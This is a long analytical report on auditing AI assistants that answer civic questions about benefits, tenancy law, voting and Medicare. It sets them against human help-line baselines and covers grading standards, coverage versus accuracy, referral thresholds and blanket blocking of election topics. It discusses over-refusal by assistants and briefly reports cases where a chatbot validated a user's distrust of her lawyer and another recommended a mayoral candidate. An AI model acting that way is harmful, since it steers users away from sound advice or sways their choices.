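The main argument for letting assistants apply rules is that many people have nobody else to do it. During the pandemic, unemployment claimants in Florida and Wyoming reported waiting on the phone for eight hours or more. Ho and colleagues note that call centers usually close by 4 p.m. and often rely on their newest, least experienced staff. Auditors have published error rates for the federal tax help line, but nobody publishes them for these centers, so it is unclear whether a claimant who gets through receives a better answer. If an assistant only states the earnings formula, the claimant has to do the calculation alone.

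People without lawyers already use AI for more than general information. Kalish cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI-generated writing in over 18 percent of court filings by people representing themselves. The software makes mistakes, so the figure is rough.

The strongest objection to applying rules to a person's case is that people leave out facts without knowing they matter, as with the dates in the Indiana question. This is a reason for assistants to ask questions before they answer, but they can still apply the rules. In Vals AI's test on food assistance, letting models ask follow-up questions nearly doubled the pass rate. But an assistant can ask only about facts it recognizes as relevant, and many people will not have the notice or pay stubs in front of them.

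Critics also object that nobody is held responsible when a chatbot gives wrong advice. A lawyer who gives bad advice can lose a license or face a malpractice suit. A claimant who loses benefits because of a government chatbot would probably have no remedy, because American courts rarely hold the government to an employee's wrong advice. The Supreme Court has justified this rule as protecting public money and Congress's control over spending. But the rule also applies when a caseworker gives wrong advice, so it is not a reason to prefer the caseworker. Private companies are more likely to be held liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

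People may also trust a personal answer more than a web page. The legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky argue that automated guidance makes complicated law look simple and that its instant, personalized and unqualified answers encourage people to rely on it. Ho and colleagues caution that this argument is largely theoretical.

The paper proposes letting agencies automate a decision wherever testing shows that staff make fewer errors with AI than without it. It defends this as a reading of the handbook's phrase about facts that lead to only one conclusion. The proposal is sensible as policy but strained as a reading, because the handbook is about the facts of one person's claim, and a lower average error rate does not make a doubtful claim clear.

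### Lawsuits, bills and company policies

A federal court in Illinois may soon decide whether an AI company can be found to be practicing law. Nippon Life, an insurer, says that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later asked her lawyer about reopening it. The lawyer said that the release she had signed ruled this out. According to the insurer, she then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it replied that she had. The insurer says she fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings, one of which contained an invented citation. If this account is accurate, the argument about people with no lawyer does not apply to her, because she had one and ChatGPT's reply led her to reject sound advice.

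Nippon is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, aiding abuse of the courts and practicing law without a license. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that "advances access to justice" and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency, but the two statements are compatible because a product can be useful without intending anything. Nippon answers that OpenAI is responsible for the tool it built. The case was still pending in October 2026. Its outcome may settle less than people hope because Nippon sued under the older Illinois law, written for unlicensed individuals, and not under the 1917 law on corporations.

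New York's Senate Bill S7263 would ban chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already forbid an unlicensed person to give (quoted by the law firm Dechert). Users could sue for their losses. Whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot would be liable, but not a developer that only licenses the technology (Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). A legal aid group that put a chatbot for tenants on its website could therefore be liable even if the model's developer was not. Chatbot owners would also have to tell users, in easily readable type, that they are talking to an AI (Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*).

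Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, defends the bill by comparing a chatbot that claims to be a doctor to a person who does. That is a good argument against impersonation, but the ban would also cover a chatbot that never claimed to have a license. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and practice begins. Stating the notice period would presumably be safe, since anyone may do so, but telling the tenant that June 14 was too early might not be. StateScoop reported that a Senate committee advanced the bill 6–0 in early 2026. In July, the New York State Senate's page for the 2025 bill listed it in the Rules Committee.

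AI companies' policies mostly make users and business customers responsible for involving a professional. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires businesses that offer consumers legal guidance through Claude to have a qualified professional review it and to disclose the use of AI. An auditor can't learn from either policy how the company's app will reply to a tenant who asks for legal advice.

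### What to grade as correct

The auditor has to choose a standard before testing. The table applies both views to the notice that the tenant received on June 3.

| Question | If assistants should give only general information | If assistants may apply rules |
|---|---|---|
| What is the notice period? | 14 days, counted from the day after the tenant receives the notice | The same |
| Is this notice valid? | The 14-day rule, how to count, what else can matter, and where to get legal help | June 14 is too early, so the notice appears invalid; check the lease for a longer period |
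| Should I move out? | What a landlord must do before removing a tenant, and where to get legal help | The same, plus the likely results of staying or leaving; no firm recommendation without knowing whether the tenant can pay |

A reply that gives the wrong period fails under either view. So does one that says only "it depends on your case", because it tells the tenant nothing useful. A reply that correctly tells the tenant that June 14 is too early fails only under the stricter view. The auditor should record that reply as overstepping and not count it as a factual error, so that the results distinguish assistants that give true but forbidden advice from those that get the law wrong.

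Ho and colleagues used both standards in one study. For the question about quitting because of ill health, they expected the reply only to explain that eligibility depends on the case and to give a link. For the $7,000 question, they graded the conclusion. Each choice is defensible, but the resulting scores measure different things. The standard for the health question is also too lenient, because many states allow such claims and a claimant who reads only that eligibility varies may never apply. Even an auditor who wants only general information should require the reply to mention the exception for ill health.

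The right standard depends partly on who runs the assistant. Federal guidance restricts what a state agency's chatbot may tell a claimant, so an audit of that chatbot should report replies that exceed those limits. Those rules don't restrict what ChatGPT may tell a tenant, so the auditor can reasonably give full credit when it correctly applies the law to the tenant's case. Where the law is unsettled, as in Illinois, the auditor can grade every reply by both standards and publish both rates.

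## Counting referrals and refusals

An assistant can also avoid the risk of a wrong answer by sending the person elsewhere. If the Nevada resident asks on October 27 whether it is too late to register, the assistant can explain the rule (an answer), explain it and link to the state's registration page (an answer with a referral), give only the link (a referral only), or say only that it doesn't discuss elections (a refusal without help). Librarians who said "don't know" and didn't suggest anyone else to ask were also refusing without help.

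A referral deserves credit only if it leads to a useful source. Telling a resident to "check official sources" doesn't help, and neither does a dead link or a link to another state's website. The page also has to be in a language the resident reads. In the audit Gardner reports, only 15 percent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish. A question such as "Which state do you live in?" is not a refusal, so the tester should answer it and grade the response that follows.

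### Coverage and accuracy

Suppose an auditor asks two assistants the same 100 questions.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85 | 38 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 2 |
| Referrals only | 5 | 60 |
| Coverage | 95% | 40% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 89% | 95% |

Coverage is the share of all questions that the assistant answered. Accuracy among answered questions is the share of those answers that were right.

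If the auditor counts only wrong answers, B's error rate is 2 percent and A's is 10 percent. B looks much safer by this measure, but an assistant that answered nothing would look safer still. Excluding referrals from the total also makes B look better, because it may have answered only the easy questions. If the auditor instead counts every referral as an error, B's rate rises to 62 percent and A's to 15, although B gave only two wrong answers. Scoring refusals this way also rewards guessing, because a wrong guess counts no more heavily against an assistant than a refusal.

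Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that any single score over all the questions must count a refusal as right, wrong or something in between. They compare a model that answers 5 percent of questions with 99 percent accuracy to one that answers 80 percent with 90 percent accuracy. The second might also reach 99 percent if it answered only the questions it was surest about. They therefore compare models at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. An auditor can't adjust a consumer app's coverage, but can compare two assistants on the questions both answered and also publish each one's coverage and accuracy.

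By these measures, the Washington Post's voter guides had 52 percent coverage for congressional districts and 78 percent accuracy. Coverage can also differ by language. In Gardner's audit, voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. It would be better to report these outcomes separately, since a second try may get past a technical failure but won't get past a company's block.

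Testing through an API can make coverage look too high. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that the consumer version of Gemini refused more often than the other models because of its safety filters. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that their API tests may have bypassed similar filters for election questions.

### When to answer and when to refer

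Whether A or B serves people better depends on what a referral is worth. Let a right answer be worth b, let a wrong one cost c, and let a referral be worth r. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. The assistant should answer when this is more than r, which means when

p > (r + c)/(b + c)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a referral earns 0.5, and a wrong answer loses 4 because it can cause someone to lose their vote. The threshold above which answering scores better than referring is then a 4.5/5, or 90 percent, chance of being right. With these values, A scores 85 − 40 + 2.5 = 47.5 points and B, the cautious assistant, scores 38 − 8 + 30 = 60, so B is better.

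*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to decide. Illinois State University's library gave 15 points for a full answer, 10 for a good referral and 0 for a wrong answer, so a librarian maximizing the score would answer when more than two-thirds sure and otherwise refer the question.

The value of a referral depends on whether people follow it. If following one is as good as getting a right answer, and ignoring one does no harm, r is the share of people who follow referrals. The 90 percent threshold then corresponds to half of people following them. If only one in ten do, r is 0.1 and the threshold falls to 82 percent. A's replies then score 45.5 points and B's score 36, so A, which answers more questions, is the better assistant. The two assistants score the same when about 27 percent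 of people follow referrals.

Ignoring a referral may also do harm, though. Someone who closes the app and forgets to register loses their vote, as does someone who believes a false deadline. If ignoring a referral always did as much harm as a wrong answer, the threshold for answering would equal the share of people who follow referrals. If 60 percent follow them, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 60 percent likely to be right.

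A link to the official page next to the answer also lowers the threshold, because some people will check the page and catch any mistake. If t is the threshold without a link and g is the share of people who check, the new threshold is (t − g)/(1 − g). This assumes that the page is right and that checking takes no effort.

| Assumption | Threshold for answering |
|---|---|
| Half follow a referral; the others lose nothing | 90% |
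| One in ten follow it; the others lose nothing | 82% |
| One in ten follow it; each of the others loses 1 point | 64% |
| Half follow a referral, but only one in ten check a link beside an answer | 89% |
| Half open the link in either case | 80% |

In the last row, people who open the link get the right information whether or not the assistant answers. The answer makes a difference only to people who don't open the link, who would otherwise get no information.

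A benchmark designer can get a very different threshold by valuing refusals differently. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule but gives a needless refusal a penalty of 2 points, because the person then has to seek help elsewhere. With a penalty of 4 points for a wrong answer, its threshold is 40 percent, less than half the 90 percent above. The value of a refusal is the designer's choice, not a fact about voters, so an auditor who combines everything into one score should show how the ranking changes with r.

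Lei and colleagues found that models that answer more questions correctly aren't always better at declining unanswerable ones. They tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no definite answer, for example because a fact was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 percent of the answerable questions, compared with 61 percent for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62 percent of the unanswerable ones, compared with 80 percent for GPT-5. This matters for benefits questions, where people often leave out a fact that decides the case.

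The rule also requires an estimate of p, and the assistant's own confidence may be a poor one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to give wrong answers when they had too little information, and their stated confidence was unreliable. An auditor can use measured accuracy instead. De la Fuente and colleagues graded replies in English and found that 7 percent of those about Georgia and 28 percent of those about Ohio were outdated or inaccurate. If incomplete answers count as right, the average model was above the 90 percent threshold for Georgia and well below it for Ohio. A company could reasonably let a model answer questions about Georgia and have it refer people with questions about Ohio elsewhere.

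### The States United study

States United's most important measure of how useful a reply is to a voter is whether it refers them to the state's official election website. Its researchers ran two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google Search.

In the first round, three researchers asked how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections were. They covered Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. They tested Google on September 5–17, 2025, and ChatGPT on October 10–22. About 7 percent of Google's responses and 8 percent of ChatGPT's contained a factual error.

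In January and February 2026, two researchers repeated the three questions for Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania and added others about polling places, mail ballots, candidates, swing states and the counting of results. They used the free version of ChatGPT without logging in, and tested Google in a private browsing window and from the election-skeptic account. They checked each response against official sites for errors and omissions, and recorded whether it mentioned or linked to the state's election website.

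This time they found no factual errors, but ChatGPT mentioned the state's website in only 39.4 percent of its responses. Google did so in 55.6 percent of its written summaries. Both mentioned it far more often when asked about the nearest polling place.

| | ChatGPT: mentioned site | ChatGPT: linked to it | Google summaries: mentioned site | Google summaries: linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest polling place | 88.2% | 82.4% | 100% | 66.7% |
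| All other questions | 33.6% | 31.5% | 50% | 26.4% |

This gap is unsurprising, since an assistant can't name a polling place without the voter's address. Because of the gap, the overall rates depend on the mix of questions. If 42 percent of the questions had been about polling places, the same share as in calls to election office hotlines, ChatGPT's referral rate would have been about 56 percent.

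These rates also count answers that include a referral together with replies that only refer, so an assistant that explains everything and adds a link could have the same high rate as one that explains nothing. A full, correct answer without a link may serve a voter better than a link alone. Missing links matter more when the answer is incomplete, as ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor usually were. Responses about candidates almost never linked to a state election site, and ChatGPT's responses cited five or six Wikipedia pages on average.

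Google began replacing summaries with lists of links on about February 2. Summaries in the private window had averaged 224.5 words, and the new responses contained a nine-word sentence above the list. Summaries came back on some days, and in spot checks Google kept writing them for topics other than elections.

Google's links-only responses contained an average of 9.6 links, of which 1.6 led to state government sites in the private window and 1.9 in the election-skeptic account. States United nevertheless recorded that none of these responses mentioned or linked to a state election site, because no text recommended an official site. In the terms used here, Google had switched from answering to referring, and its referrals were vague. A voter could reach the state's site but had to pick it out of the list.

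The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed. Its answer included accuracy, fewer invented facts, publishers' concerns and making AI search more profitable. They treat profitability as Google's stated reason, but a language model's explanation is weak evidence of why its operator made a decision.

The fall in errors between the rounds is also weaker evidence of progress than it seems. States United's president, Joanna Lydgate, says in *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) that errors "dropped to zero", but the questions and states had changed. The original questions may also have become easier. In September 2025, a search for a state's primary date could easily have returned the 2024 date, and by January more pages would have listed the 2026 date.

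States United could make a fairer comparison with the responses it already has. All three original questions appear in the second round, so it could compare their error rates in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, leaving out the lists of links. This comparison would use fewer responses, and the change in the calendar would still affect it.

### What the companies did in 2026

Several companies connected their assistants to official data, which makes correct answers more likely and so strengthens the case for answering. On October 20, two weeks before the election, OpenAI announced that Democracy Works data on registration, deadlines and voting locations were available in ChatGPT in the United States, in all languages. ChatGPT would also link to official sources and, after the polls closed, show vote counts from The Associated Press.

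Google no longer blocked election questions entirely. In December 2023, it announced that it would restrict Gemini's responses to them, and in 2024 it applied similar restrictions to AI Overviews. By June 2026, Gemini and AI Mode were answering such questions, but ordinary Google searches still showed no AI text for them in a quick test by Bernard (2026) in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. On September 9, Richardson (2026) announced in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google was adding official polling locations and deadlines to all three. The same Google search could therefore have produced a summary in January, a list of links in February and official data in the fall.

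According to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), the data come from state and local election offices and include early voting and ballot drop-off sites. They cover elections in communities of more than 5,000 people. A feed of places and dates may not answer a question about rules, such as whether a tribal identity card is enough to register online in Nevada.

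Anthropic relied on web search and a banner for TurboVote, which Democracy Works runs. The banner is like the pop-up Anthropic had tried in 2024. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the banner appears on Claude.ai when people ask about registration, polling places, dates or ballots. States United recommends that other companies copy the banner because it is separate from the generated text and so appears even when the answer is wrong.

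Anthropic also tested more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95 percent. Anthropic concluded that people who ask about the midterms are consistently "routed to up-to-date information". But a search can return an outdated page, or the model can misread a current one. Two months later, only 64 percent of Sonnet 4.6's English answers in the ten-state study were accurate and complete, even though it had web search.

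The other companies announced less. In August 2024, X told Minnesota's secretary of state that its assistant, Grok, would direct people to vote.gov, a federal website, when they used election-related terms (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024)). In June 2026, Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, which develops Grok. Meta's election statement did not mention safeguards for its chatbot, Microsoft had published nothing new for the midterms, and Perplexity's 2024 election hub was inactive. Some of these companies may have added protections later or without announcing them.

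### Do people follow referrals?

There is very little evidence on whether people open the links that assistants give them, although the threshold depends on it. States United recorded the links that assistants displayed, not whether anyone opened them. The statements by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe links and banners but give no click rates. Reporting on individual voters doesn't show how often people open the links either. In one case described by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Claude gave a Los Angeles voter details of each race and links to voter guides. Claude also recommended a candidate for mayor, so the voter had less reason to open the guides.

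The companies could fill this gap without revealing anyone's conversation. OpenAI could publish how often people open an official link after an election answer, and Democracy Works could count the visits that come from Claude's banner. Clicks are an imperfect measure, because a person may open the page without finding the rule, or may skip the link and type the address later. Comparing click rates after answers with those after bare referrals would be especially useful, because people satisfied with an answer may ignore the link beside it.

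Until such figures exist, an auditor can calculate the results for several plausible rates. The choice between the two assistants above depends on whether the true rate is above or below 27 percent.

### Blocking election questions

A block is a referral or refusal that a company applies to a whole subject. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied blocks in Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini during the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Copilot's block appeared to be a separate layer of software, added in May 2024, that stopped the model's answer and showed a stock message instead. One message said that Copilot couldn't respond to the topic and suggested Bing's search results, which is hardly better than a refusal without help.

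The argument for blocking is that a false deadline can keep someone from voting and that election offices are responsible for the rules they publish. Isabel Linzer, who works on elections policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CyberScoop that companies help voters most by connecting them directly to key official sources, such as the website where they can register. A block also takes effect immediately, while improving a model's answers about fifty states takes time.

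Blocks have been uneven. Stanusch and colleagues found major inconsistencies between languages. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) gave Gemini 24 prompts about the European Parliament election for each of 20 countries, asking it to rate political parties. Gemini answered 17 of them for Cyprus but only one for Poland. A single company's restrictions can therefore vary greatly from place to place, though these results don't show how Gemini handled questions about registration.

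Blocks also withhold right answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses "lost value" for cases in which a model declines a question it would have answered correctly. An auditor can estimate lost value by asking the same model the blocked questions through its API, if the block doesn't apply there. If the model gets 90 of 100 blocked questions right, the block has prevented 10 wrong answers and withheld 90 right ones. Suppose a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and half of people follow the referral and get a right answer that way. The block then does as much good as harm. If fewer people follow the referral, or if the model gets more than 90 right, answering is better.

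Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as those who used a search engine. This weakens the general case for blocking political topics. It is less relevant to voting procedures, where someone who understands the issues perfectly can still miss a deadline because of one wrong date.

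For the 2026 products with official data, answering and linking to the right official page was probably better than blocking. People who would never have opened the link still get help from the answer, and the link protects some of the people who receive a wrong one. Blocking is easier to defend for a narrower set of questions, such as those about a state whose rules a court changed that morning, or those in languages in which the assistant often gets the rules wrong. Even then, the assistant should name the office that has the answer and link to its page in the user's language.

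## Comparing assistants with the people who answer the same questions

To decide whether people should rely on an assistant, an auditor needs to know both its error rate and a human baseline, the measured performance of the people who would otherwise answer the same questions. For example, an assistant that gets one answer in ten wrong is a poor substitute for a county clerk who is always right, but a good one where the county office never answers the phone.

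A fair baseline meets five conditions. The testers contact the people the user would otherwise reach, which for the Nevada resident means whoever answers the phone at the county registrar's office, not an election lawyer. Staff and assistant get the same questions, and they get them in the same weeks because rules and products change. The same graders mark both sets of answers without knowing their source. Unanswered calls count as failures because the caller still doesn't know the deadline.

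### Test calls to the federal tax help line

Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), began making test calls to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in the 1970s, after a House committee asked whether people who phoned with tax questions were getting through and getting correct answers. Ho and colleagues recount that the first small test, in 1978, was encouraging. Staff answered about 96 percent of the calls, and about 87 percent of their answers were correct. But callers whose harder questions went to a specialist got a correct answer only 79 percent of the time.

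Ten years later the results were worse, and the two agencies measured them differently. GAO judged 64 percent of answers correct in the 1988 tax season, while the IRS, using its own test, judged over 70 percent correct. For 1989 they agreed in advance on 62 questions and on what a correct answer to each had to contain. GAO's *Monitoring the Accuracy and Administration of IRS' 1989 Test Call Survey* (1990) reports that eight IRS employees made 14,876 anonymous calls to 29 call centers over 11 weeks, and that staff answered 62.8 percent of the questions correctly.

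To give a correct answer, staff often had to ask for a missing fact or explain how the answer depended on it. About two weeks into the test, the IRS added a looser category for answers it considered "not wrong" but that fell short of the agreed standard. At the time, people who sold their home could postpone tax on the profit if they bought another and moved in within a set period. The IRS wanted credit for replies that gave the time limit but didn't mention moving in. GAO refused, because someone who followed that advice could make a mistake on their tax return. GAO's stricter standard also suits civic questions. A reply to the Nevada resident, for example, has to mention the identity card for the same reason.

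### Why the IRS switched to real calls

The IRS eventually gave up test calls. According to Rosage's *The Evolution of IRS Telephone Quality Measures*, staff had learned to recognize many of the testers, even though the questions changed from time to time. Test callers could also ask only about tax law, because most other questions require a real taxpayer's records. In 1997 the IRS set up a center in Philadelphia where reviewers listened to real calls without the caller or the employee knowing which ones. Ho and colleagues write that the test-call system is still in use, but Rosage, who worked at the IRS, describes its replacement. The 91.4 percent accuracy on tax-law questions that Ho and colleagues cite for 2023 therefore probably comes from real calls.

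Reviewers of real calls make mistakes too. TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general's office that audits the IRS, rechecked 111 tax-law calls from early 2018 and found that IRS reviewers had misjudged the accuracy of eight.

The scoring rule can affect results much more than such mistakes. Until 2003, a call failed if the employee made any error, even forgetting to give an identification number. Rosage compares that year's scores under this rule with scores for the same calls based only on whether the caller got the right answer. Accuracy rose only from 80.1 to 82.0 percent on tax-law calls, but from 68.4 to 88.2 percent on calls about people's own tax accounts.

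Tax-law accuracy then rose from 80 percent in fiscal year 2004 to 90.3 percent in the first part of fiscal year 2007, according to White House figures. The most recent outside check, TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), covers other subjects, such as unpaid balances, refunds and identity theft. Auditors listened to 200 recorded calls from February to May 2025 and found that callers got inaccurate information in 14 of them, or 7 percent. The auditors found some fault with 52 calls, including dropped connections and holds of up to 35 minutes.

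These accuracy rates leave out people who never reached an employee. In fiscal year 2025, IRS staff answered 28 million calls out of 68 million attempts, or about 41 percent. Some of the other callers heard a recorded message that may have told them what they needed. The IRS's own measure of access long left out most of its phone lines. It covered only 30 of 110 in 2018, and the IRS replaced it in January 2026, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. TIGTA insisted in *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025) that being able to reach someone is part of the service.

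### Medicare help lines

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. For GAO's *Accuracy of Responses from the 1-800-MEDICARE Help Line Should Be Improved* (2004), investigators asked the public help line six questions 70 times each in July 2004, timing the calls to match the line's usual traffic. Staff answered accurately in 61 percent of the calls and inaccurately in 29 percent. Callers got no answer in the other 10 percent, mostly because staff transferred them to a closed office or accidentally cut them off. Among the calls that got an answer, 68 percent were answered accurately.

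The staff worked from written scripts, which did not always help. Asked when Medicare pays for a power wheelchair, one employee thought "trunk strength", meaning upper-body strength, referred to a car and told the caller that Medicare would pay only if the wheelchair fit in the trunk. Staff gave wrong answers to a question about a $600 credit for prescription drugs in 55 of 70 calls, usually because they needed a second script and didn't look for it.

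In one month, Medicare's routine monitoring showed about 94 percent accuracy across all questions, while a separate study found between 39 and 69 percent on questions about the new drug benefit and discount cards. The drug questions may have been harder, but the routine reviewers also accepted calls in which staff gave some correct information without fully answering. The 94 percent figure is therefore probably too high a human baseline for an assistant graded on complete answers.

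GAO also tested the lines that doctors called with billing questions. American Medical News (2004) reports that staff gave correct and complete answers in 4 percent of 300 calls, and that more than half the answers were wrong. Those lines had different staff and took different questions, so these results are weak evidence about the public line.

In 2006 GAO placed another 500 calls to the public line, asking five questions 100 times each. Staff gave inadequate or incorrect answers about a third of the time, though they answered one question correctly in 90 percent of calls (California Healthline's *Drug Benefit Help Line Offers Inadequate Answers*). The White House (2006) objected that GAO's callers had no Medicare numbers, which staff routinely ask for. Its press secretary said people who called to sign up got accurate answers 93 percent of the time. The objection is fair for questions that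 require a person's records. A comparison with ChatGPT should leave those questions out, because ChatGPT can't see the records.

The newest hidden test of people who answer Medicare questions covers State Health Insurance Assistance Programs, which offer free counseling. For *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*, Dugan, Peterson and colleagues (2025) hired mystery shoppers aged 55 and over to pose as people nearing 65. The shoppers made 306 attempts at 131 sites in 16 states between September 2023 and August 2024.

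The shoppers completed all 45 visits in person but only 139 of 261 attempts by phone. The most common reason a phone attempt failed was that nobody called back within two business days. Averaged over the questions, the counselors they reached gave accurate and complete answers 40 percent of the time and accurate but incomplete ones 34 percent. About 18 percent of answers had no real substance, and about 7 percent were incorrect. The true share of incorrect answers may be higher, because the shoppers picked the description that best fitted each answer and could overlook small errors.

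Shoppers who phoned reached a counselor in 53 percent of attempts, and those counselors gave complete and accurate answers 36 percent of the time. Counting failed calls, a caller had about a 19 percent chance of getting a complete and accurate answer to an average question.

The scoring probably undervalues some referrals. When shoppers asked whether a particular doctor belonged to a plan's network, 57 of 88 counselors said something like "ask the plan", which was scored as having no substance. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be better advice than a confident answer from the plan's directory, because those directories are often wrong. An auditor who gives an assistant credit for a useful referral should give the counselors credit too.

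### State offices that don't answer

Researchers have measured how often people who call unemployment insurance and food assistance offices reach a person, but there is almost no data on what callers are told. For *A Note on the Level of Customer Support by State Governments*, Dube, Mullainathan and Pope (2021) had research assistants make 2,000 calls to state offices with application questions. Callers reached a person more than 80 percent of the time in New Hampshire and Wisconsin but less than 20 percent in Georgia and New Jersey. Tax offices and Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, were easier to reach than unemployment or food assistance offices, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. States with poor phone service did not seem to compensate with better websites or online chat.

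Chicago Booth reports that the callers never reached anyone about unemployment in ten states, including Nevada and Michigan. Dube and colleagues did their study during the pandemic, when claims were far above normal, so the lines may be much better now. In July 2025, Michigan's chatbot correctly answered 7 of 11 hard questions. If Michigan's phone line had still been unreachable then, the fair comparison for a claimant who needed an answer by phone would have been between the chatbot and no answer at all.

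### What election officials say about eligibility

Tests of election offices have mostly concerned one difficult subject, voting after a criminal conviction. The Sentencing Project's *A Crazy-Quilt of Tiny Pieces* (2005) reports on telephone interviews with almost a hundred local officials in ten states. Thirty-seven percent misstated their state's basic eligibility rule or didn't know a central part of it.

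In 2008 the Brennan Center and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) put the same questions to every local election office in some states and to a sample of offices in others. They concluded that officials did not understand the basic rules. The ACLU adds that interviewers' phone calls repeatedly went unanswered. The ACLU of Nebraska found that nearly half of the county officials it contacted gave inaccurate information, more than ten years after the state had restored voting rights to people two years past the end of their sentences.

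In a survey of all 46 South Carolina counties, about 5 percent of officials were wrong about whether residents with felony records could vote, but an average of 48 percent were wrong on questions about misdemeanors and convictions in other states (Smith, in *Ex-felons' voting rights fool officials*). The newest of these surveys is from Tennessee, where the League of Women Voters found county officials who did not understand how people get their voting rights back, according to Public News Service (2023), which gives no error rate.

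At least some of these were open interviews, in which the interviewer wrote down the official's name. Librarians did somewhat better when they knew about a test, so callers who hid their purpose might have heard even more mistakes from officials. But few voters ask about convictions, and the results don't show how often election offices give the wrong registration deadline. A clerk who is asked for the deadline fifty times a day may almost never get it wrong.

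### Why 55 percent and 89 percent can't be compared

GPT-5.5 scored 89 percent in English in the ten-state study of June 2026, 34 points above the old 55 percent rule for reference desks. The two tests differ in question difficulty, scoring, channel (such as phone, visit or typed message) and era, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how the chatbot compares with a librarian. The help-line tests show how much each of these differences can change the rate for a single service.

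| What differs | Service | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | South Carolina election officials, harder and basic questions | 52% and 95% |
| Scoring | IRS account calls in 2003, old and new rules | 68% and 88% |
| Channel | Medicare counselors, by phone and in person | 36% and 52% |
| Era | IRS tax-law calls, fiscal years 2004 and 2007 | 80% and 90% |

The librarians answered questions on any subject, often from printed books, while GPT-5.5 could search the web. But the ten-state study gave preference to states with difficult rules and required complete answers. Together, these differences could easily produce a gap of 34 points or hide a larger one. GPT-5.5 might well beat the librarians of 1986 on the questions they faced, but that wouldn't help a voter in 2026 decide whether to phone the county.

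Newer figures can mislead in the same way, even when the grades have similar names. Medicare counselors gave incorrect answers about 7 percent of the time, while 12 percent of the English replies from the six models in the ten-state study were outdated or inaccurate. The counselors answered questions about health plans and the models answered questions about voting, so these figures don't show that people make fewer mistakes than assistants.

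### Has anyone tested both?

A limited search, mostly for Medicare studies, found no study that put the same civic questions to an agency's staff and to AI assistants and graded both. Some similar studies use a different comparison group. *ChatGPT, What Is a Deductible?* (Langston, Charness and Boot, 2023) tested ChatGPT and three other assistants on Medicare terms and facts, and compared them with Medicare enrollees, who ask an agency's staff such questions rather than answer them. Google Assistant did significantly worse than the enrollees.

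Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a plan to compare VoteMate, an AI assistant for voters, with leading language models on accuracy and neutrality, but not with election officials. In an earlier experiment with 2,474 voters, the team compared those who used an AI voter guide with those who used their preferred source of information. The reported results cover voters' opinions of the guide, their intention to vote and their choices, but not the accuracy of the answers.

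Gosciak and colleagues tested caseworkers on food assistance. The caseworkers scored 49 percent by themselves on hard questions, but they knew it was a test, so the score doesn't show what an applicant would have heard on the phone.

The IRS would be well placed to run a proper comparison, since taxpayers can move from its debt-collection chatbot to a live chat with an employee. The chatbot gives prewritten answers, so it would be only a rough stand-in for an AI assistant. But according to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), the IRS had not assessed the accuracy of either service. The IRS's chat data were also unreliable, and one report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows three.

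An earlier IRS trial shows that it can also be hard to know whether staff used software to answer. In 1989 the agency gave some phone staff a computer program that showed them which questions to ask the caller. Ho and colleagues report that accuracy seemed to rise by 21 percentage points. GAO then pointed out that the IRS hadn't checked whether staff used the program properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused to pay for more until the agency had tested it further. Staff at a county office today may likewise look up an answer with an AI assistant, so an auditor who wants to compare people with assistants should ask the offices after the test whether staff used one.

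### A matched comparison, with invented numbers

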